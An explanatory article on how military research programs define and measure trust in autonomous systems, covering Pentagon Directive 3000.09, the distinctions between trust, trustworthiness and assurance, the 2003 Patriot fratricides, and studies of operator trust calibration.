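# How defence research programs operationalize trust in autonomous systems

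## Why defence research asks about trust

Military researchers study trust in autonomous systems to learn when people have good reason to let a machine act without continuous human control, and what evidence could give them that reason. The field draws on psychology, software engineering, mathematics and law. Armed forces want machines that can work where radio links fail or events move too fast for an operator, but a commander who sends out such a machine has less chance to correct it. Researchers mostly use "trust" to mean a person's attitude, the belief that a system will help them reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they could come to harm. Trustworthiness is a property of the machine and its use, and assurance is the justified confidence of whoever has to authorize that use.

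The Defense Science Board, a panel of outside experts that advises the Pentagon, treated trust in 2016 as one of the main considerations in whether the US military adopts autonomous systems more fully, as Route Fifty's *Self-improvement for autonomous systems* reported the following year. The pressure to adopt them has grown since. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, described plans to bring the services' scattered drone efforts under a single headquarters by October 2027, with a mission to build cheap uncrewed systems rapidly and at scale. A force that buys machines in such numbers needs a quick way to decide which of them it can rely on, and it is far from obvious that one exists. (The US Department of Defense has also used the name Department of War since September 2025, as Congressional Research Service's *Defense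 Primer* (2026) explains.)

### Autonomous systems and their learned parts

An autonomous system is a machine that chooses and carries out actions toward a goal without continuous human control. One example is an uncrewed aircraft that taxis to the runway by itself. A camera photographs the taxiway ahead, and a neural network uses each image to estimate how far the aircraft has drifted from the painted centreline. Steering software with no learned parts then uses that estimate to turn the nose wheel. The network is called a learning-enabled component because its behaviour comes from training data, in this case a large set of labelled taxiway images, rather than from rules an engineer wrote. If an image causes the network to make a wrong estimate, the steering software may do exactly what its programmers intended and still drive the aircraft onto the grass.

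*Progressing Towards Assuredly Safer Autonomous Systems* (2020), from the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), describes trials in which Boeing and its research partners taxied a small test aircraft for the agency. The teams put an obstacle in the aircraft's path and, separately, degraded its camera feed, two situations that a training set may cover poorly.

Autonomy and artificial intelligence are often confused. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) treats autonomy as the delegation of a task to a machine, and AI as a means of carrying it out. A weapon can be autonomous without AI. For example, since the early 1990s the Israeli Harpy drone has been able to find and attack enemy radars without an operator's help, by homing on their signals, which doesn't require a neural network. According to Just Security's *The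 Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, this arguably makes it an autonomous weapon under the Pentagon's present definition. The newer difficulty arises when a machine acts by itself based on what it has learned.

### Humans in, on and out of the loop

Writers on military autonomy usually sort systems by what the operator does. A weapon with a human in the loop engages only targets that a person has selected. A weapon with a human on the loop selects and engages targets by itself while a person watches and can stop it. A weapon with a human out of the loop needs no further intervention once switched on. The Congressional Research Service matches these phrases to the Pentagon's own categories: semi-autonomous, operator-supervised autonomous, and autonomous. The match is slightly inexact because the Pentagon counts an operator-supervised weapon as one kind of autonomous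 weapon, since the machine still picks the target even if a person can intervene.

The same hardware can fall into different categories of human involvement. Anduril, a US arms company, marketed its Altius drones as having an operator on the loop. But Just Security points out that the company's chief executive said in 2023 that the operator makes the final decision on whether to engage, which puts the operator in the loop. The level of human involvement therefore depends partly on procedures and orders, so a tester cannot determine it by examining the drone alone.

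Even the most restrictive category has an unclear boundary. A semi-autonomous weapon may attack a "specific target group" that an operator has selected, such as a particular tank formation. Just Security gives the example of a brigade that launches a drone swarm at a formation that scouts saw twenty minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover. If the drones then search the area for individual tanks, the Pentagon's definition does not make clear whether the operator selected those targets.

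### Why older certification does not fit learned software

Regulators had a working method for safety-critical software long before neural networks entered vehicles, but learned components disrupt every part of it. In civil aviation, developers who follow the DO-178C standard write down what the software must do, trace each requirement to the code that implements it and all code back to a requirement, and test until they have exercised the whole program. The approval covers that finished version.

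Engineers cannot trace each requirement to the part of the taxiing aircraft's network that implements it. The network's source code is a fairly short set of instructions for multiplying and adding numbers. Its behaviour depends on the numbers themselves, often millions of them, which the training process set, and no engineer can point to the ones that implement "find the centreline in rain". There is also no exact requirement to trace back to, because nobody has written down in terms of pixels what a centreline looks like. This is a large part of why developers turned to training data. Measuring how much of the code the tests have exercised is also uninformative, since a single photograph runs practically every line.

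DARPA put the problem more strongly in 2020, calling machine learning "inherently unpredictable" and saying it lacked the mathematics to guarantee correctness. "Inherently unpredictable" is slightly too strong, because a network with fixed weights will, in principle, give the same answer to the same image every time. But its engineers cannot predict its answer to an image they have not tried.

Testers can try very few of the inputs an autonomous aircraft could receive. Even a crude camera of 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 shades of grey, can produce 256^10,000 different images, a number about 24,000 digits long. Nearly all of these are meaningless speckle that the aircraft will never encounter, but no one can list all the ones it will, such as images with low sun, wet tarmac or tyre marks across the paint. Testers of older software cope with large input spaces by arguing that similar inputs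 lead to similar behaviour, so one test can stand for many. That argument is weak for neural networks, because a change too small for a person to notice can alter the output completely. The Department of Defense says one of the main difficulties its testers face is opaque components whose performance in untested scenarios is unknown.

Autonomous systems and their surroundings can also change after deployment. Developers may retrain a component after its first months in service, and some designs keep learning in the field. Even a network that never changes can encounter conditions that have drifted from its training data. According to Route Fifty, developers in 2017 set a system's assurances once, at deployment. DARPA wanted "continual assurance", in which engineers keep gathering and checking evidence during use, and set up its Assured Autonomy program to develop it.

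A driver who meets something unexpected can slow down and think, but the taxiing aircraft can rely only on what its builders foresaw and what it learned in training. Without an operator, responsibility for safety therefore shifts from the user to the designer, developer and tester, according to the Department of Defense's guidebook. These people often work from poor instructions, and the guidebook lists many complaints about the requirements testers receive, including that they are too broad, too narrow, inconsistent or impossible to test.

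### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The central US rule on autonomy in weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012. The current public text is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023) reports that this revision left the core of the policy unchanged. The directive defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention ..." It applies only to weapons, and it excludes mines and cyber capabilities as well as unarmed platforms. It would not cover the taxiing aircraft unless someone armed it.

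The directive neither bans autonomous weapons nor requires a human in the loop, though many people believe it does. Before the 2023 revision, CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* pointed out that the phrase "human in the loop" appeared nowhere in Pentagon policy. The belief has persisted inside the Pentagon too. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a June 2026 news report, a department official cites the directive for the claim that a human operator "has always been in the loop".

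US policy requires designers to build each weapon so that the people who command and operate it can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when it uses force. A 2018 US government paper, which the Congressional Research Service quotes, calls "appropriate" a flexible term whose meaning varies with the weapon, the setting and even between functions of the same weapon. A commander can exercise that judgment by deciding where, when and why to use the weapon, without controlling it manually afterwards.

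The testing rules require testers to check the weapon in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts. The weapon must finish its engagement within the time and area the commander intended. If it can't, it must break off or ask the operator for more input. Trained operators must be able to understand its controls, see its status and switch its functions on and off. After a weapon enters service, the organization that owns it must watch for changes in its design or surroundings that call for new tests. Software changes also need testing to show that they have not degraded critical safety features. Before fielding, the Department of Defense also wants proof that engineers can reprogram the system fast enough to correct unintended behaviour.

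Unless an exemption applies, an autonomous weapon also needs two rounds of senior approval. The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve it before formal development. Before fielding, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the under secretary for research and engineering. A later version goes through both rounds again if its algorithms, targets or intended environment differ so substantially that the earlier approval doesn't cover it.

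The senior review does not apply to semi-autonomous weapons, to operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, crewed platforms or uncrewed vehicles against objects such as incoming missiles, or to weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review in cases of urgent military need, though Congress now requires notice of any waiver.

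For researchers, the important words in the directive are "sufficient confidence". Testing and training have to provide it, but the Department of Defense sets no number for it, such as a failure rate or a quantity of test hours. The department does not require zero risk. It defines minimizing failure as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still meeting the mission, and adds that the aim is not a weapon that never engages anything. The directive also makes the research under secretary responsible for overseeing new testing methods and "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability". The department therefore made its approvals depend on measures that somebody still had to develop.

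The rule may change soon or may already have changed. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update of the directive within 90 days, by early September, and annual reviews afterward. The update was still pending in late July 2026, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon met the deadline. The memorandum also requires that AI for national security be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and defines each term in a sentence.

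According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), a Senate committee's draft defence bill would write the review process and the human-judgment rule into law and create a repository of failures and near misses. The draft would assign much of the checking to the Pentagon's operational test office, which the year's budget request proposed cutting by two-thirds.

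### Who builds the methods and who approves the weapons

The officials who sign these approvals mostly rely on research organizations to develop ways of judging a machine. DARPA funds teams in universities and companies to work on a hard problem for a few years and then moves on. The US services also run their own laboratories, chiefly the Air Force Research Laboratory, the Naval Research Laboratory and the Army Research Laboratory, which can stay with a subject for decades. In Australia, the Defence Science and Technology Group is the defence department's research arm, and the government set up the Trusted Autonomous Systems centre to bring companies and universities into the same work. Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) and Defence Research and Development Canada (DRDC) do research for their defence ministries. NATO's Science and Technology Organization brings together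 scientists from allied countries to work on shared problems.

None of these bodies can clear a weapon for use by publishing a good result. A research program typically ends with a method, some software and a demonstration, and it may meet its own goals without changing how officials decide whether to approve a weapon. After the first phase of Assured Autonomy, its manager Sandeep Neema told DARPA's press office that important work remained before the technologies would be eligible for real-world deployment. Test manuals are one way research reaches the offices that approve weapons. The Department of Defense's guidebook recommends several techniques that defence researchers have worked on for years, but a program manager can leave them out because the guidebook is not binding.

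The people who need to trust a machine also need different things. The Defense Science Board's list, which Route Fifty quotes, runs from operators and commanders through designers and testers to lawmakers and the American public. An operator with four seconds to act has no use for a mathematical proof, and a legislator can do little with an operator's feeling that the drone is usually right. Over the years defence researchers have worked with at least eight meanings of trust:

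- an operator's attitude toward the system, which psychologists try to measure and to match to what the system can do;
- an explanation that lets a person see why the system acted, or how sure it was;
- agreement between the system's choices and human values, including the law;
- a proof that a mathematical model of the system meets an exact statement of what it must do;
- a limit that a simpler, trusted monitor enforces while the system runs;
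- a structured argument, with evidence attached, that the system is fit for a stated use;
- a test record;
- confidence between institutions, such as two allied governments, or a ministry and the company that supplies its software.

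## How trust, trustworthiness and assurance differ

An operator, an engineer and an official may all say they trust the same drone but mean different things. The operator expects the drone to help (trust), the engineer has found that it works (trustworthiness), and the official has seen enough evidence to permit its use (assurance). Researchers don't always distinguish the three. *Developing AI Trust* (Razin and Alexander, 2024) cites a count of more than a hundred academic definitions of trust in technology.

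### Two psychological definitions

Two papers supply most of the definitions in use. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) is about people who work together. It defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, based on the expectation that they will do something important, whether or not they can be monitored or controlled. Predictability isn't enough for trust. For example, employees won't risk bringing bad news to a boss who always punishes people for it, even though the boss is predictable.

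In their model, how much one person trusts another depends partly on a general tendency to trust and partly on the other's perceived ability, benevolence and integrity. Ability means the skills that make someone effective in a particular domain, so a manager might trust an analyst with figures but not with an important customer. Benevolence is how far the trusting person believes the other wants to do them good, apart from any profit motive. Integrity is the perception that the other follows principles the trusting person finds acceptable. Someone can have some of these qualities without the others. For example, a mentor may be able and honest but feel no particular attachment to a junior colleague, who may then hesitate to confess a mistake.

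Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, adapted this kind of research to machines. They define trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help someone achieve their goals when the situation is uncertain and leaves them vulnerable. Beliefs about the machine shape this attitude, which shapes an intention to rely on the machine, and the intention leads to reliance, a behaviour, if circumstances allow. For example, an operator may trust an automatic controller but not use it because there is no time to switch it on.

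*Trust Us* suggests a simple link between the two definitions. People weigh their attitude toward a system (Lee and See's definition) against the risk they perceive, and the result is their willingness to rely on it (Mayer and colleagues' definition). The same opinion of a drone might be enough for an officer to send it over an empty field but not over a village.

Lee and See's definition is probably the more useful of the two for a tester, because it separates what people feel from what they do. Lee and See also name two opposite errors. Overtrust is trust that exceeds a machine's capabilities, and it can lead to misuse. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* let a faulty navigation system carry them off course for 24 hours, until the ship ran aground. Distrust is trust that falls short of the machine's capabilities, and it can lead to disuse, as when operators in paper mills rejected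 automated controllers that could have helped them.

### Trustworthiness and assurance

Neither definition states what a machine must be like to deserve trust. David Tate works at the Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government. Tate (2021), in *Trust, Trustworthiness, and Assurance of AI and Autonomy*, calls a system trustworthy to the extent that it meets three conditions:

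- when people use it correctly, it dependably does its intended job well;
- when people use it correctly, it dependably avoids doing undesirable things;
- its intended users dependably use it correctly.

The condition about users is the unusual one. Tate's example is a self-driving car that sometimes needs its driver to act suddenly after hours of boredom. The car may drive well and alert the driver at the right moments, but people are very bad at monitoring a task they have no part in, so the car isn't trustworthy. Trustworthiness in this sense depends on both the machine and its users, so an army could make a weapon less trustworthy by giving it less experienced crews, even if its software stayed the same.

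Tate calls a system assured when the relevant authorities have "sufficient justified confidence" in its trustworthiness to authorize its use in specified contexts. How assured it is depends on whose trust is needed, how much confidence that authority requires given the risks and benefits, and how much confidence the evidence supports. Directive 3000.09 also requires "sufficient confidence", but Tate adds "justified", which excludes confidence based on a hunch or on success in the last war.

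Tate compares machine learning with the early days of civil engineering, when it was often easier to build a bridge than to know how much weight it could bear. In this comparison, trustworthiness is the bridge's strength, assurance is an inspector's well-founded knowledge of that strength, and trust is a driver's willingness to cross. A strong bridge that nobody has tested is trustworthy but not assured, and drivers may trust a weak one.

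The Department of Defense makes a similar distinction in its September 2025 guidebook for testers of autonomous systems. It treats trust as a "personal, human feature" that varies with many factors, and trustworthiness as a feature of the system that testers can measure more objectively. The testers' job is to find out when a system performs well, when it is unsafe or unreliable, and where its performance remains uncertain. They also check whether its interfaces give everyone who works with it, from maintainers to commanders, the information they need. Military leaders are responsible for managing differences in soldiers' personality, education and experience through training.

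This division of labour is practical because a tester can't change a soldier's temperament, but it puts less weight on users than Tate does. If a poorly trained crew misuses a sound machine, Tate would call the system untrustworthy, while a program manager could conclude from the guidebook that the system passed and the crew was at fault. The department reduces this risk by also asking testers to examine how control passes between machine and operator.

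### Whether designers can build trust in

Tate wrote his paper partly against a phrase. Technology executives and researchers had been urging developers to "build in" trust, and he thought this simply wrong. His argument has three premises:

1. The people with a stake in a system need different things, all of which go by the name of trust.
2. Each of those needs calls for different evidence and arguments.
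3. Design alone cannot meet any of them.

It follows that a developer can't build trust into a machine the way a watchmaker builds in accuracy.

Different audiences clearly have different needs. A commander needs assurance. An operator needs to rely on the system to the right degree, which depends on training and familiarity as well as test results. Congress wants a justification for the money, and the public wants to believe that the system serves national security within ethical limits. But Tate overstates the differences when he calls these challenges "fundamentally unrelated", because all of these audiences have an interest in how often the system fails and under what conditions. Tate himself assumes some overlap when he recommends test plans that serve every audience's needs together with little redundancy. Some needs also differ only in degree. For example, a safety regulator may tolerate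 less risk of injury than an insurer does.

Tate's best example of how different audiences need different evidence is the return of the Boeing 737 Max. American Airlines publicized that its first flight after the grounding carried the company's president, the captain's wife and the first officer's mother. This information might have been useful to nervous passengers, but not to regulators. In Razin and Alexander's military example, developmental testers need to see more of an algorithm's workings than operators, who mainly need to know what the system is for and when to expect it to work.

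The airline example also shows a danger in the premise, because a relative on board is very weak evidence that an aircraft is safe. Lee and See cite a study in which readers trusted a research article more when a formal photograph of its author appeared beside it, and Razin and Alexander report that even a pretence of transparency can raise trust in an AI system. If anything that persuades an audience counts as evidence, a ministry could satisfy the public with displays unrelated to the system's performance. It is safer to say that audiences need different selections of evidence, all of which should bear on whether the system works.

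The conclusion depends mostly on the claim about design, since a clever developer might build in something different for each audience. This claim is also the easiest to challenge, because design strongly affects how people rely on machines. Lee and See describe an experiment in which more realistic images led people to rely more on a display that cued them to targets. In another, brightness indicated how reliable each source of information was, and participants gave the reliable sources more weight. The brightness result is a problem for Tate because the display moved people toward the right amount of reliance.

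Tate accepts much of this. He agrees that designers have to build much of the teamwork between people and machine into the hardware and software, and that later changes to training or interfaces generally can't rescue a bad design. But he argues that good design is not enough. Operators' trust changes with experience and with events outside their work with the machine. Developers often can't tell which displays and procedures will produce appropriate reliance until customers and users have tried them, so they can't finish the work alone. A better operator display also does little to give a regulator the argument it needs.

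I think the reply succeeds, but it leaves Tate with a weaker premise, that design supplies only part of what people need. Some of the people he criticizes might agree. The engineers Palmer, Selwyn and Zwillinger wrote that trust "must be built into the system", but Tate concedes that they meant building trustworthy systems, and they also expected customers and users to help choose the methods. The disagreement is therefore partly about wording. The wording could still matter in a contract, if a ministry that pays for "built-in trust" sets aside no money for training or gathering evidence.

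### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US Army's Patriot air defence system shot down two friendly jets. MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005) names the dead as Kevin Main and David Williams, the crew of a British Tornado, and Nathan White, who was flying a US Navy F/A-18. John Hawley's *Patriot Wars* (2017) gives the fullest account of the human side. Hawley, a psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s and helped the Army investigate the shootdowns.

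Patriot has a semi-automatic mode, in which an operator must authorize each shot, and an automatic mode, in which the system fires unless an operator stops it. Engineers had adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, a system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, in cluttered air where it is much easier to mistake one object for another. When the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, it advised crews to leave the automatic mode off. Crews used that mode against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991, and the Army came out of the war very confident in it. Hawley warned of trouble in an unpublished paper the following year. The Army later reduced its crews' experience and training.

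In the first shootdown, Patriot classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and the rules allowed the crew to engage such a target in self-defence. Afterwards commanders wanted a second look before any launch, so units put their launchers on standby but left the system in automatic mode. Then radar interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He only wanted to prepare, but because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. There was no ballistic missile, and the interceptor's seeker found the F/A-18.

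Hawley concludes that the Army had trusted the system naively, and the Tornado case fits that description well. The Army's confidence came largely from engagements with ballistic missiles, which were poor evidence that the software could recognize a friendly aircraft. The F/A-18 case fits less well, because by then commanders were wary enough to hold their launchers back. The tactical director gave an order whose effect he had forgotten or never known, without ever deciding to rely on the machine's judgment. Overtrust alone doesn't explain that death, but Tate's condition about users covers it, because the crews could not dependably use the system correctly.

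Patriot also lacked assurance, even though the Army had authorized its use. According to Razin and Alexander, tests before the war included a few intercepts of aircraft, tens of passes by live aircraft and hundreds of simulated flight paths. During the war, friendly aircraft flew tens of thousands of sorties, many with features that the tests had not covered. So the evidence did not justify the Army's confidence. After the second shootdown the Air Force, which had operational control of the Patriot units, withdrew their authority to fire, even in self-defence.

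Investigators and researchers disagree about how much blame the crews deserve. Razin and Alexander hold that in both cases the operators had the time and means to see that the tracks were not missiles. An Army board reached a similar conclusion about the F/A-18 engagement and recommended a reprimand for the tactical director. Hawley calls this hindsight bias, because the crews did what the Army had trained them to do. *Machine Failing* (2024) uses the shootdowns to support a theory that flaws in acquisition and software development contribute to military accidents.

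Hawley's team blamed both the designers and the crews, as he explained in *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011). The designers had automated every function they could and left operators to watch for errors, which people do badly. The crews had then relied too much on the automation. This seems the most convincing reading because it explains why well-drilled crews failed in the same way twice.

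The repairs are also relevant to Tate's claim about design. The Army added a control called Weapon Safe, which requires operators to consent explicitly to each engagement. This change to the machine directly altered crews' reliance on it. But it also changed how crews used the system, and Hawley's team was mildly surprised to find that the crews therefore needed even more training.

### Software that helped only in trials, and machines nobody uses

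In another of Tate's cases, software for interpreting medical images helped doctors find cancers in controlled experiments. In ordinary clinics, it raised costs without improving detection, and in some cases patients did worse. Tate cites a 2015 study of mammograms by Lehman and colleagues for these results. The explanation he reports is the laboratory effect, in which people behave differently when they know they are in an experiment. This is plausible, but the study he cites for the effect dates from 2008, so it can't have tested whether the effect explains the later findings.

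If the explanation is right, the software could do its job, but its users in the clinic didn't use it as well as the volunteers had. Somebody still has to decide what correct use is. If the radiologists followed every instruction and still found no more cancers, the software itself failed. A manufacturer who can call every disappointing result misuse can never be proved wrong, so Tate's conditions only have force if someone writes down what counts as correct use before the trial begins.

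A system that works well and safely but that operators leave switched off is harder to classify. *A Conceptual Model of Operationalizable Trustworthiness for Autonomous Systems* (Máté, Perez-Palacin and colleagues, 2026) would call it technically trustworthy but untrusted. Under Tate's definition, it could hardly count as trustworthy, because users who refuse to switch it on are not dependably using it correctly. Operators' prejudice alone could therefore make a sound machine untrustworthy, which is an odd result. Tate's definition is still the better guide for someone deciding whether to buy the machine, because an unused system protects nobody. Keeping the machine's faults separate from the users' doubts makes it easier to find out what has gone wrong.

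Refusing to rely on automation can be as dangerous as trusting it too much. Hawley points out that operators who control the automation too tightly may be overwhelmed when many ballistic missiles arrive at once. Lee and See suggest that a simpler, less capable machine may sometimes perform better overall, because its operators can understand it well enough to know when to rely on it.

A trustworthy system may also go unused because no authority can establish that it is trustworthy. Tate thought in 2021 that developers would soon face this problem with real systems. Persuading operators to trust the system wouldn't solve it, because the authority would still lack evidence.

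### Whether a machine can be benevolent

The concept of ability applies fairly easily to machines, but benevolence does not, because a machine such as an autopilot has no goodwill toward anyone. Mayer and colleagues limit their definition of trust to parties who seem to act with a will of their own.

Researchers have adapted the idea of benevolence to machines in two ways. Lee and See replace it with purpose, meaning why the designers built the machine and whether people are using it as the designers intended. Máté and colleagues similarly argue that a system cannot "intend" good, and that benevolence can then refer only to the good intent behind its design. Razin and Alexander keep the word but redefine it as the expectation that a machine supports or shares the particular goal someone has entrusted to it.

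Designers' intentions are weak evidence of how a machine will behave. Patriot shot down a Tornado, though nobody has suggested that its builders wished the crew any harm. The evidence is weaker still for a learning-enabled component, because its behaviour comes from training data and may differ from what anyone intended. Agreement between the system's goals and its user's is more useful evidence, because testers can check it. It is also distinct from ability, since a route planner may be very good at finding the fastest road when the commander wanted the most concealed one.

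Benevolence, in its ordinary sense, still applies to the people who sell the machine. Razin and Alexander note that vendors have an interest in maximizing trust, whether or not their product deserves it. Benevolence also affects operators, because people tend to attribute motives to machines, particularly ones that speak. A friendly voice could therefore raise an operator's trust without making the machine more trustworthy.

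## Measuring whether operators trust a system the right amount

An operator's trust is calibrated when it matches how trustworthy the system is in a given situation. To check this, researchers have to measure both the system's trustworthiness and the operator's trust. They measure trust by asking operators how much they trust the system, observing what they do with it, or recording bodily signals such as gaze and heart rate.

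### Why the acceptance rate is misleading

Suppose a drone's software labels 100 vehicles as military or civilian and gets 80 right. Two operators, A and B, each review all 100 labels and accept 90. A accepts 78 correct labels and 12 incorrect ones, while B accepts 72 correct and 18 incorrect.

| | Operator A | Operator B |
|---|---|---|
| Labels accepted | 90 of 100 | 90 of 100 |
| Wrong labels accepted | 12 of 20 (60%) | 18 of 20 (90%) |
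| Right labels rejected | 2 of 80 (2.5%) | 8 of 80 (10%) |
| Good decisions in total | 78 + 8 = 86 | 72 + 2 = 74 |

Operators A and B each accept 90 of the software's 100 labels, slightly too many given that 80 are correct. B accepts 90% of the correct labels and 90% of the wrong ones, as we would expect if B chose 90 labels at random. B therefore makes 74 good decisions, fewer than the 80 that would come from accepting everything. A catches enough of the errors to do better than the software alone.

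Matching B's acceptance rate to the software's reliability would make B's decisions worse. If B accepted only 80 labels, still at random, about 64 of them would be right and 16 wrong, and B's good decisions would fall from 74 to 68. B needs to get better at telling when the software is wrong, and a tester can only see this by counting wrong labels accepted separately from right labels rejected. The two mistakes also have different consequences, since accepting a wrong label could kill civilians and rejecting a right one could let a missile launcher escape.

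Testers need many errors to measure these shares well. In this example, if A and B were equally good at spotting wrong labels, a gap as large as 12 versus 18 out of 20 would occur by chance about 6% of the time. Software that is right 999 times in 1,000 would produce 20 errors only after about 20,000 labels. Testers can plant extra errors, but operators who see errors often will probably become more watchful than they would be in service.

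Whether an operator trusts a machine too much also depends on how well the operator could do the job without it. Taylor (2022), in *Toward Calibrating Trust in Autonomy*, a presentation from the defence contractor SoarTech, borrows a definition with three probabilities from the researchers Okamura and Yamada:

- P_auto is the chance that the machine succeeds at the task;
- P_man is the chance that the user succeeds without it;
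- P_trust is the user's estimate of P_auto.

Overtrust means P_trust > P_man > P_auto, so the user rates the machine above their own ability when it is actually worse. Undertrust is the reverse, P_trust < P_man < P_auto. For example, a pilot who would win 70% of dogfights overtrusts software that would win 60% if they think it would win 75%. An estimate of 65% would still be too high, but it isn't overtrust under this definition because the pilot would rightly keep the controls.

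This is practical because it identifies the errors that lead to a bad choice, but it assumes that users know their own ability. A pilot who would win 50% of fights but expects to win 70% may refuse to hand over to software that would win 60%, even after judging the software perfectly. The formulas would not detect this error.

### Questionnaires

One standard questionnaire, which Jian, Bisantz, Drury and Llinas published in 2000, has 12 statements about an automated system, such as "the system is deceptive" and "the system has integrity". Respondents rate each from 1 (not at all) to 7 (extremely). The answers may not support the single trust score that researchers often want from such a scale.

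Crowell, Forster and colleagues (2023), in *Potential Indicators of Team Trust Measured in a Next Generation Combat Vehicle*, used this scale at the Army Research Laboratory. Seven soldiers spent two weeks in a simulator, crewing one armoured vehicle and controlling two robotic ones with the help of several automated aids. Their answers to the seven positive statements tended to rise and fall together, as did their answers to the five negative ones, though more weakly. But the positive and negative answers were almost uncorrelated with each other (an average correlation of −0.02). Crowell and colleagues therefore scored trust and distrust separately.

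Seven people are too few to settle how the scale works, but the result is plausible. A soldier may find a targeting aid dependable and still be wary of it, which is arguably the best attitude. On a single total, that soldier could score the same as one who has no opinion.

Questionnaires capture what people believe about a machine well, but they capture change poorly because researchers usually hand them out after a mission, when an operator may have lost and regained confidence several times. The people who answered the early versions also differ from the people who will use the weapons. *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems* (Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) points out that researchers validated the existing scales mostly on civilians, or on young military personnel with little experience of soldiering.

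### What operators do with the system

Operators' behaviour is closer to what a commander cares about. In *Effects of Trust Calibration on Human-Machine Team Performance in Operational Environments*, Hartzler, Scielzo and colleagues (2023) had 28 people direct simulated drones to find tornado survivors and bring them supplies. Only five had flown drones or operated their sensors before. Each participant flew four 12-minute missions, two with four drones and two with eight. The system recommended flight paths, and its advice switched between good and poor every three minutes without warning. The poor paths could send a drone out of the search area or through smoke.

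In a study by Hartzler and colleagues, participants could accept a recommendation without looking at the path, look at the path before deciding, or reject the recommendation. Hartzler and colleagues treated these choices as signs of high, medium and low trust, respectively. They also asked participants to rate their trust from 1 to 5 during the mission, which avoids the long delay before a questionnaire. Participants more often behaved in ways that suggested high trust when they reported high trust, so the two measures broadly agreed.

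But an operator can accept advice without trusting it. With eight drones to manage and survivors dying, a participant might accept a path because there was no time to check it. Someone who checks every path may just be careful. Behaviour shows reliance, which depends on workload and risk as well as trust. It also matters whether the advice was good, and Hartzler and colleagues counted how many good and poor recommendations each participant selected, which is the comparison that separates operators A and B.

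Scielzo and Lin (2025), in *Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust when Controlling Collaborative Combat*, used the live ratings in an F-16 simulator. Their employer, the training company CAE, paid for the study. Half of the 28 participants were experienced military pilots, and the other half had little or no flying experience. Participants directed four uncrewed aircraft against enemy air defences, and the system gave a confidence score for whether each radar signal came from a real target or a decoy. Average trust was 3.82 out of 5 in missions with mostly good advice and 2.37 in missions with mostly bad advice.

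This large difference shows that people can adjust their trust to a machine's performance. But the participants had unusual help, because they learned from a message after each decision whether they had been right. A pilot in a real war may never learn that a destroyed target was a decoy.

Scielzo and Lin also concluded that participants based their trust on the system's first few recommendations and did not significantly revise it when accuracy changed. That would be a worrying form of miscalibration, but the evidence is shaky because the paper's table and text give different sequences of good and bad advice for two of the four missions.

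The live trust ratings had no significant relation to how accurately participants identified targets, although the paper's discussion implies that they did. Trust scores from a questionnaire after each mission did correlate with accuracy (0.41). But good advice from the system would raise both trust and accuracy, so this correlation doesn't show that trusting the system made anyone perform better.

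### Gaze, heart rate and brain signals

Physiological sensors appeal to researchers because they can record continuously without interrupting the operator. Researchers at the Army Research Laboratory hope to eventually have a system that detects when a crew's trust has become too high or too low and intervenes. For this to work, the signals would have to indicate trust rather than effort, boredom or fear.

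Crowell and colleagues compared about 300 physiological and behavioural variables with their seven soldiers' questionnaire answers. Average heart rate rose with trust in the automated aids on one questionnaire (a correlation of 0.37) but was unrelated to trust in the same aids on the Jian scale (−0.02). The researchers also state that heart rate fell as soldiers trusted their human teammates more, but the correlation in the report's table is 0.04, which is indistinguishable from chance.

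Even if none of the 300 variables had anything to do with trust, about 15 would pass the usual 5% test against any one questionnaire score by chance. Crowell and colleagues strictly corrected for this in part of their analysis, and some links remained significant, including one between trust in the aids and how much a soldier's pupils varied in size. But all the measurements came from the same seven people, so these links may partly reflect lasting differences between individuals. One model separated wary soldiers from unwary ones perfectly, but the researchers suspected that it had fitted the quirks of a small data set.

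Soldiers used fewer adjectives on the radio when they trusted the aids more, perhaps because they relied on the shared map for the details. Trust was unrelated to how quickly crews hit an enemy vehicle after it came into view. If larger studies find the same, commanders would have to ask how useful a rise in measured trust is.

Gaze is also hard to interpret. Gibbs, Tanner and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Real-Time Model of Trust in Human-Machine Team Paradigms*, reused eye-tracking data from the tornado experiment and predicted that trusting operators would look for longer at the important parts of the screen. Crowell and colleagues cite earlier work in which operators looked less often at systems they trusted. Both could be right, since the prediction concerns how long each look lasts and the earlier work concerns how often operators look. But a designer who saw only that an operator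 was staring at the display could not tell whether the operator trusted the system.

Gibbs and colleagues trained their model on trust ratings labelled "high" or "low" relative to each participant's own median. A model trained on these labels can at best detect when someone trusts the system more than usual, so it can't identify someone who always trusts the system too much. The researchers also excluded six participants whose ratings hardly varied, although a calibration system would most need to detect operators whose trust stays the same whatever the machine does.

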